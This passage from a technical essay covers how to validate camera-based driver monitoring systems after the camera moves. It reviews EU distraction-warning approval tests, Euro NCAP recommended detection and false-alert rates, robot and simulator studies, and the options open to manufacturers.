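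The same rule applies to false alarms, with hours in place of events. If a monitor gives no false warning in $T$ hours of ordinary driving, its rate is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in 20 hours takes 60 hours without a false warning. Measuring false alarms takes much less work than measuring misses, because people only have to review the moments when the monitor gave a warning. To find phone use that the monitor missed, somebody has to watch all the video or stage the event. A driver can stage a glance at the lap, but can't safely fall asleep on a public road for a test.

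### What EU law tests

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires cars, vans, buses and lorries to have distraction warning systems. According to the European Commission's *Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023, which sets out how manufacturers must comply, the requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2026.

The annexes define the dangerous direction of gaze from the driver's eye point, 635 mm above a reference point on the seat. Area 3, the region that must trigger a warning, starts 30 degrees below this point. It excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side, unless the manufacturer chooses to include part of these zones. The time limit is 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h and 6 seconds from 20 km/h, with up to 1.5 seconds more in difficult conditions declared by the manufacturer.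 The rules don't prescribe a camera position, and the requirement is the same wherever the camera is mounted because all these directions are relative to the vehicle.

For approval, an independent testing body does a spot check in the new vehicle:

1. A test driver drives until the system has counted them as attentive for a minute.
2. The driver looks at one of up to 14 kinds of place, such as a knee, the gear shifter or the infotainment screen, and keeps looking until the warning comes or is at least 3 seconds late.
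3. The tester repeats this for every place at two speeds.
4. If a warning comes more than half a second late or not at all, the driver tries again up to twice, with a different action each time. The system fails only if both of these attempts fail as well.

One test driver is enough. By default, the driver has no beard, wears no glasses, hat or mask, and sits with their eyes within 10 cm lengthways and 5 cm vertically of the reference point.

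The repeat attempts make the check lenient towards random misses. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of missing each glance, it fails all three attempts at a given place only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Across 14 places and two speeds, it passes the whole check about 80% of the time. A monitor that misses 30% of glances still passes 46% of the time. The check is much better at finding systematic errors, the kind a camera change tends to cause. A model that always misreads a look at the left knee from the new position will fail all three attempts.

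But it finds them only for that driver and only below the 30-degree plane. In the earlier face-crop example, a model on the mirror camera misclassified glances at the rear-view mirror as glances at the road. That model could still pass if it recognised downward glances, because neither the mirror nor the road is in Area 3. The system's design has to minimise false warnings in real driving, but there is no numerical limit on them, and the spot check scores only missing and late warnings.

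The manufacturer must also submit evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, who should represent a broad part of the EU's driving population. The annexes set no minimum number of drivers. The clause closest to a change of camera covers validation done on a different vehicle. It requires the documents to link that validation to the requirements for the new vehicle, but it doesn't define a sufficient link. Depending on the approval authority, a careful geometric argument or a brief assurance could satisfy it. The clause also doesn't require the manufacturer to repeat the driver tests when the camera moves.

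The minimum requirement for detecting a blocked camera is similarly low. A fault warning must appear if the sensor measures no light at all. A camera knocked towards the side window still measures plenty of light, so this minimum does not require a warning for it.

The Commission defends the modest level by saying that drivers and seating positions vary and that the technology is immature. It plans further requirements by July 2027. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) told the Commission in January 2023 that the draft rules were weak and did not match the urgency of the problem.

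The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) separately covers drowsiness. Deans and colleagues report that it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Systems have to warn a driver who is sleepy enough to need some effort to stay awake, and manufacturers validate them in their own studies with at least ten people. A system can rely on steering alone, so approval under this regulation needn't involve the cabin camera.

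UN Regulation No. 183 on distraction warning builds on the EU text. The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted it in March 2026 by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). It is expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026).

### Recommended rates from Euro NCAP

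Euro NCAP does publish numerical criteria, but they apply to a car's star rating, not to permission to sell it. The current *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) dates from July 2026 and revises a version that has applied since January. The manufacturer submits a dossier, and a laboratory checks selected claims in the car. Deans and colleagues report that the dossier has to state each sensor's mounting position, so the assessor at least knows where the camera is.

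In the results form of Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), the maker enters false alerts per hour and the share of true cases detected, next to recommended values. The form also separates "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Separate results are useful for a new camera because a viewpoint that shows head turns clearly may show the iris poorly.

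The table gives the values that Deans and colleagues took from the first version of the guidance (March 2025). The values in the last column come from the $3/T$ rule.

| Driver state | Recommended detection rate | Recommended false alerts per hour | Hours without a false alert needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Short distractions, phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 60 |
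| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 3,000 |

The recommended detection rates are low enough to allow a monitor to miss six out of ten sleeping drivers. The false-alert rates are strict, but the recommended amount of test data is too small to confirm most of them. The guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours of natural driving by three people, and even 100 hours without a false alert shows only that the rate is below about 0.03 an hour. For detection, the guidance suggests ten test cases per driver state. A monitor that detects only half of all long distractions would still detect at least eight of ten in about one in 18 such tests.

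A test by the laboratory can't add much precision to the estimated rate of false alerts. The laboratory records them during an ordinary road drive, and the March 2025 version of the test set no minimum length for that drive. A monitor that gives false distraction alerts at ten times the recommended rate would have a 37% chance of giving none during a two-hour drive. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* describes these spot checks as verifying selected aspects of what the maker has declared.

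China's recommended standard GB/T 41797-2022, as Deans and colleagues describe it, instead tests the monitor with a robot that has a lifelike head. In a stationary vehicle under artificial sunlight, the robot closes its eyes, yawns, uses a phone and performs other behaviours, and the monitor has to recognise at least 95% of them. The robot can repeat the same movement exactly for two camera positions, so any difference in detection comes from the camera, although a robot can't represent the variety of human faces.

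### Models that change after approval

UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to track software versions and to assess before each update whether it affects an approved system. This works well for a supplier that retrains a model for a new camera, tests it and sends it to cars as a new version, but poorly for test-time adaptation, because a model that changes its own weights on the road has no fixed version to assess.

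Two international standards help in reasoning about the safety of driver monitors, but neither sets a pass mark for them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation, such as a working camera in a position the model wasn't trained on. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to machine learning in vehicles, including the choice of training and test data. Deans and colleagues searched for an international technical standard that defines how to test driver monitors and found none.

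EU rules already allow a distraction monitor to adapt a little, by calibrating itself for up to a minute of driving. If calibration estimates only the camera's rotation, say within 5 degrees of the design position, an engineer can test the monitor at the limits of that range and at points in between. No comparable test exists for a method that adjusts thousands of network weights in response to whatever the camera records. Such a method would produce 100,000 different models in a fleet of 100,000 cars, and the experiments on correlated video described earlier showed that some could become much worse than the original.

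A maker could instead test the update procedure on long recordings, including difficult ones such as an hour of a driver slowly becoming drowsy. It could also return the model to its approved weights every time the car starts, which would limit the damage from any one journey. Neither step would show how the model behaves on a kind of journey missing from the recordings. The annexes also require that inspectors at the periodic roadworthiness test be able to check the integrity of the monitor's software electronically, where the vehicle's technology allows it. This is a practical obstacle because a comparison with the approved version would flag every car whose weights had changed.

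### Evidence from real vehicles

Little public evidence exists on how well driver monitors in production cars work. Deans and colleagues found no published accuracy results from a standardised test for any system on the market, and no independent performance data on retrofit systems. The maker of Guardian claims that its system reduces fatigue events by 93% and distracted driving by 68%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure. Guardian's staff also review recorded events and alert fleet managers, so any reductions would be due to both the staff and the camera. Academic papers on camera-based drowsiness detection report accuracies from 72% to 99.6%, mostly from laboratory tests and often with people who pretended to yawn.

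The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that rates cars, tests monitors in partially automated vehicles in daylight on a flat, straight road. The test driver covers the camera, hides their face, or looks away from the road while still facing forward, and the testers record whether the car issues alerts in time. The tests show whether a monitor detects when the driver isn't visible to the camera, which is an important safeguard after a camera move. They don't provide a miss rate, and they test each car model only with its own camera position.

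In *On Transferability of Driver Observation Models from Simulated to Real Environments*, Morales Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2023) tested a model trained on driving-simulator data in a real automated car. They recorded seven people doing the same kinds of distracting activity as in the simulator data. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 46.6%, with large differences between activities. The light, the car, the people and the sensor all changed, so the camera's share of the drop is unknown. Seven people are also too few to predict the result for other drivers. The study is still a strong warning against approving a monitor on simulator results alone. Apparently for the same reason, the EU annexes require a maker that validates in a simulator to compare its input data with data from the real vehicle.

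Manufacturers' manuals list conditions in which a monitor may not work. Mazda's list includes sunglasses, hats, masks, beards, long fringes, sudden changes of light, other sources of near-infrared light, a hot cabin and a second face in view. The manual for the retrofit RVS-350, as Deans and colleagues quote it, excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. These lists are useful for choosing test cases, but they give no error rates. Mazda's list doesn't include a camera that has moved, perhaps because drivers aren't expected to notice that.

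The kinds of evidence differ in how much they reveal about a new camera position:

| Evidence | What it can show about a new camera position |
|---|---|
| EU spot check | Whether downward glances by one driver trigger warnings from that position |
| Euro NCAP dossier | Detection and false-alert rates, if the maker recorded its data from that position |
| Robot test | Differences caused by the camera, for one artificial face |
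| Simulator-to-road study | The combined effect of camera, car, people and light |
| Research data from several cameras at once | The effect of viewpoint on the same moments, usually as accuracy per image or clip |
| Owner's manual | Conditions the maker already knows to be difficult |

The evidence lacks a test of a complete monitor, with its timers and warnings, on two camera positions in the same car at the same time. Each staged event would give a result for each camera, so differences between drivers would largely cancel. Suppose the new camera misses 12 events that the old one catches, and the old one misses 2 that the new one catches. If the cameras were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. A modest test could therefore show that a camera position is worse, but showing that its miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 events.

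### A maker's options

Suppose a manufacturer has a monitor that works well with a camera behind the steering wheel, but a new car will have its camera near the mirror. The most direct option is to collect labelled video from the new position, which teaches the model to interpret those images without any assumption about how the two cameras relate. A few dozen labelled images may help a great deal, as they did for driver pose after training on simulated images. However, each additional position raises the cost, and sleep and real drowsiness are hard to record however much the manufacturer spends.

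The best argument for unsupervised adaptation is its lower cost, but it saves only the training labels. Suppose a maker plans nine car models with different camera positions, and each needs labelled video of 50 drivers for training and 30 for testing. That is 720 recording sessions. If adaptation replaces all the training labels, the maker needs only the 270 test sessions, which saves more than 60%. If the maker skips the test sessions too, it cannot tell whether adaptation worked.

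Adaptation without labels makes most sense when the sensor or lighting changes but the viewpoint doesn't, as the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues showed. The unlabelled video may also be hard to get. EU rules let these monitors retain only the data they need to function, and only within a closed-loop system. Deans and colleagues take the same wording in the drowsiness rules to mean that data can't leave the vehicle. On that reading, a manufacturer would have to collect video from test cars with separate recording equipment instead of from customers' cars.

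Fixing the geometry is cheaper and easier to check. In hardware, the maker can mount the camera in the same place relative to the driver in every model, though this constrains the interior designers. The cabin around the driver still changes, so a model that uses the whole frame can still fail, as the test in a van showed. In software, the maker can normalise the face crop and convert gaze angles into vehicle coordinates. Engineers can verify the conversion in an afternoon by asking people to look at marked points. Both the conversion and the check need little data and directly address the confusion between "road" and "mirror". They can't reveal a phone hidden behind the wheel rim or enable the model to read eyelids from an angle absent from its training data.

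The last option is to switch the function off when the camera is outside the positions the maker has tested. This can't be the general solution for distraction warning in new EU cars, because the law requires a working system. But the car could switch it off in response to a fault, such as a bent bracket, if it tells the driver. Whether that makes sense depends on what the monitor controls. If it only gives warnings, a monitor that misses 30% of distractions still catches 70%, which favours leaving it on, provided it gives few false warnings and drivers don't come to depend on it.

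If the car uses the monitor to decide whether a person may take their eyes off the road, failing to detect that the driver is unavailable is much worse than disabling the feature unnecessarily. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, reflects this by requiring the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, have confirmed otherwise within the last 30 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot won't engage if its camera can't detect the driver's eyes. These defaults help when the system can't detect the driver's state, but not when the model misclassifies it with high confidence, so the maker still has to test the monitor at the new camera position.

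Given the costs, the maker of the mirror camera should probably correct the geometry first and then spend the labelling budget on a test set. If the monitor misses too much, the maker can adapt it or train it on more labels, freeze it, and test it again on drivers the maker hasn't used before. A retrofit supplier can't test every position an installer might choose, so it can test the extremes of the permitted range and several positions inside it, and use software to prevent the monitor from starting outside that range.
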